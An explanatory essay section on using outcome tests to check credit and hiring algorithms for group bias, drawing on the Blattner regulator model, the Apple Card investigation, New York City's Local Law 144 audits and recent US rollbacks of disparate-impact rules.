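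De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. It would need much of the same data about poor people as Smart Check, and it would probably make more mistakes about some groups than others. But someone it wrongly picked out would receive an unnecessary letter, not a visit from an investigator.

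## Can testing outcomes do what explanations do not?

Amsterdam ran its repaired model on real applications, compared how often it wrongly flagged each group, and found that it was biased. This was an outcome test, which compares a system's decisions or errors across groups without anyone needing to know how the system works inside. Taylor, who doubts that people have a right to an explanation, would judge automated systems with such tests instead.

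### How an outcome test works

The simplest test compares approval rates between groups, which gave the ratio of 0.57 for the lender in the port. It requires only each applicant's group and the decision they received.

Often nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask credit card applicants about their race, so analysts estimate it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, used a standard method that estimates race from the applicant's name and then adjusts for the racial makeup of the neighbourhood.

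Suppose a name suggests a 40% chance that an applicant belongs to group B, and members of group B are three times as likely as members of group A to live on the applicant's street. The odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1, or 67%, so the analyst assigns the applicant to group B. On a street where that ratio is reversed, the chance falls to 18% and the analyst assigns the same person to group A. The method therefore tends to misclassify members of minorities who live among the majority. These people often have higher incomes than the rest of their group, so leaving them out can make the minority look poorer than it is.

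Comparing errors is harder, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In the earlier example with error-free data, the lender refused a much larger share of good payers in group B than in group A. But it has repayment records only for the people it approved, and 80% of them repaid in each group, so the only comparison it can make shows no difference.

The lender could fill this gap by approving some low scorers at random. If it lent to 25 of group B's 75 low scorers and five repaid, it could estimate that about 15 of the 75 would repay. The estimate would be rough, and the lender would have to accept 20 defaults to get it.

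### A regulator who cannot read the model

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess consider what a regulator should demand when a model is too complex to describe in full. In their theory, the lender wants only to predict repayment accurately. The regulator wants accuracy too, but also dislikes a gap between the groups' average scores, so it tries to maximise

$$-E\bigl[(y-f(x))^2\bigr]-\lambda\bigl(E[f(x)\mid\text{majority}]-E[f(x)\mid\text{minority}]\bigr)$$

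Here *f*(*x*) is the predicted chance that an applicant with features *x* repays, *y* is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and *λ* is the weight the regulator gives to the gap. The regulator sees only a summary of the model, a weighted sum of a few variables that matches the model's scores as closely as possible. The regulator can dictate the weights in this summary, and the lender chooses everything else about the model.

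The regulator could instead allow only models simple enough to read in full. That gives it complete control, but the lender loses the information about repayment in the variables left out. Blattner and colleagues prove that allowing complex models is better, even for the regulator, whenever its disagreement with the lender is easier to summarise than its own ideal model. If the regulator and lender want nearly the same thing, a ban on complex models gives up a lot of accuracy to settle a small dispute. A ban can be better if they disagree strongly and the summary misses the source of the disagreement.

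The choice of summary therefore matters. One of the paper's examples is a hiring model that uses two facts, whether applicants have a degree and whether their CV has a gap. Suppose it adds 10 points for a degree and deducts 10 for a gap. Half of the men and half of the women have degrees, but 30% of the women and only 10% of the men have gaps. With equal numbers of men and women, degrees account for about 61% of the variation in scores, so a summary of the model's average behaviour limited to one fact would include the degree. It would leave out the gaps, which cause the entire 2-point difference between men's and women's average scores.

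A regulator worried about discrimination should ask for the variables that best predict who belongs to which group. If the regulator can observe the groups directly, the best summary is each group's average score, which is an outcome test.

These proofs assume that the lender can choose any model, that accuracy means a small squared error, and that the regulator knows the true pattern of repayment. The regulator must also know which differences to look for, since a summary designed to reveal differences between men and women could miss one between ethnic groups.

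Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit files, each with 518 variables. They simulated a lender that approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%, and limited each summary to five variables.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, with limits on a general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
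| Complex, with limits on a targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The complex model with a targeted summary beat both simple models on fairness and accuracy. But the simple models were weighted sums of only five variables, much cruder than the additive models that Kruschel and colleagues found to be about as accurate as black boxes, so the result is weak evidence against readable models in general. The simulation also leaves out people whom lenders had refused, because everyone in the data had received a credit card.

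The general summary removed four-fifths of the gap, more than the theory might suggest. In a second simulation, where the regulator worried about defaults in a recession, the two kinds of summary performed almost equally well. The proofs therefore support targeting more strongly than these data do.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's customer service could not explain the difference. Others, including one of Apple's founders, reported similar experiences, and New York's financial regulator began to investigate Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the lending decisions.

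For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression, a statistical method that compares people while holding other recorded facts constant. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

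When the regulator asked, the bank could explain its decision on every person who had complained. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit files, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. But American law requires lenders to explain refusals, not credit limits, so many of these customers had no right to an explanation. The regulator criticised the bank for its lack of transparency and for making customers wait six months to appeal, a rule the bank had dropped after the complaints.

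The test showed whether the bank treated men and women with similar credit histories differently, which individual explanations could not. A letter telling a woman that her credit history was short could have been accurate even if the bank had treated men with short histories better. However, the result depends on which facts the regulator held constant. If it tested the lender in the port while holding address changes constant, it would find no difference between groups A and B, because everyone with the same record gets the same decision. Similarly, a woman whose credit history is thin because the mortgage was always in her husband's name counts as fairly treated if the bank gives men with thin histories the same limit.

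The regulator acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. It did not publish the figures from its regression or explain how it determined applicants' sex, so outsiders cannot check the result.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor test the outcomes of certain automated hiring tools every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and divides each rate by the highest rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a gap that matters, since an employer that interviews only the top 5% could exclude nearly all of one group even if the same share of each group scores above the median.

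The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other evidence. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, because a bad ratio could help somebody sue them for far more than the law's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day.

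The published audits have serious weaknesses. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of them and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Some audits used artificial test data, and in one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats real people.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers. If the lender in the port shared an audit with two lenders whose results matched those in the capital, the combined ratio would be 180 ÷ 210, or 0.86. All three could publish that figure without disclosing the port's ratio of 0.57.

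Missing data are an even more common problem. 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 on this worst-case assumption. They concede that the assumption is unlikely to hold, and the figure falls to 28% on a milder one.

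The city has done little to correct these problems. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that had published none.

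The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints. (Their firm conducts such audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.) The department has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

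### Looking for a less discriminatory model

If a company in an American disparate impact case justifies its rule by a legitimate need, the claimant can still try to show that another rule would meet that need about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Lawyers call such a rule a less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose the lender in the port compares its present rule with two others:

| Rule | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio | Defaults among those approved |
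|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise address changes | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.57 | 11 of 110 (10%) |
| Ignore address changes | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Use rent payments instead of address changes | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.83 | 11 of 110 (10%) |

The lender could reasonably reject the second rule because it doubles the default rate. Keeping the first rule over the third would be much harder to justify, since the third approves as many people and leads to as many defaults. However, members of group A would get ten fewer loans under the third rule.

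With a complex model, a developer can automate the search by penalising the gap during training, as in Blattner and colleagues' formula. Raising *λ* step by step produces a series of models with smaller gaps and usually larger errors. The developer should then test them on new data, because among hundreds of models a few will have small gaps by luck. Somebody also has to decide how much extra error a model can have and still predict "about as well". In Blattner and colleagues' data, closing the approval gap with the targeted summary raised the prediction error by about 10%. A regulator could accept that increase even if a lender thought it was too large.

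### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The search matters legally only where the law prohibits unjustified disparate impact, and the US government has been moving away from that principle. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*.

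From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to credit, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau deleted that statement in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the regulation now expressly rules out disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau had already told Congress that it was looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The bureau would therefore take no action over the ratio of 0.57 in the port unless it found, for example, an email in which a manager proposed penalising address changes to keep group B out.

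The bureau can change its regulation but not the Act, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept its reading of the Act. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such lawsuit. Disparate impact is more secure in employment law, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An executive order can stop federal agencies from pursuing these cases, but rejected job applicants can still bring their own.

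States can also have their own rules. New Jersey adopted one on disparate impact, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender that switched from address changes to rent payments could answer that it applies the same standard to everybody and never considers an applicant's ethnicity. But it would have chosen that standard partly for its effect on ethnic groups, so the association's objection has some merit.

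### From a gap to its cause

Outcome tests can be narrow. New York City's audits cover sex and ethnicity but not age or disability, and each examines only one tool, even if an employer combines several with human judgement. Since measures of fairness can conflict, a company allowed to choose its own measure can pick one it passes.

Testers need access as well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's model or training data. Without these, an auditor can calculate a ratio but cannot retrain the model to look for a better one.

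A test also shows that a gap exists but not what caused it. Blattner and colleagues observe that penalties based on results come late and cannot reliably separate bad choices from bad circumstances. A bank with many defaults may have lent recklessly, or a recession may have hit its customers.

An explanation can narrow the search for a cause. In the port, the formula shows that the gap comes from address changes, and the lender's description of its training data shows how few frequent movers the model learned from. With both of these and the ratio, an investigator can argue that the lender is refusing many members of group B on little evidence.

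Records of the label, the outcome an algorithm is trained to predict, matter because a test against the same label can miss a mistake in it. Testing the American care algorithm's cost predictions against actual costs, for example, would have missed that cost was a poor measure of medical need. Where the law requires proof of intent, investigators may also need internal messages like those in the Earnest case.

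Outcome tests do little for a person whose own file is wrong. If the lender in the port refused a member of group B because their file wrongly included somebody else's missed payment, correcting the entry would get them the loan but raise the ratio only from 0.57 to 0.59.
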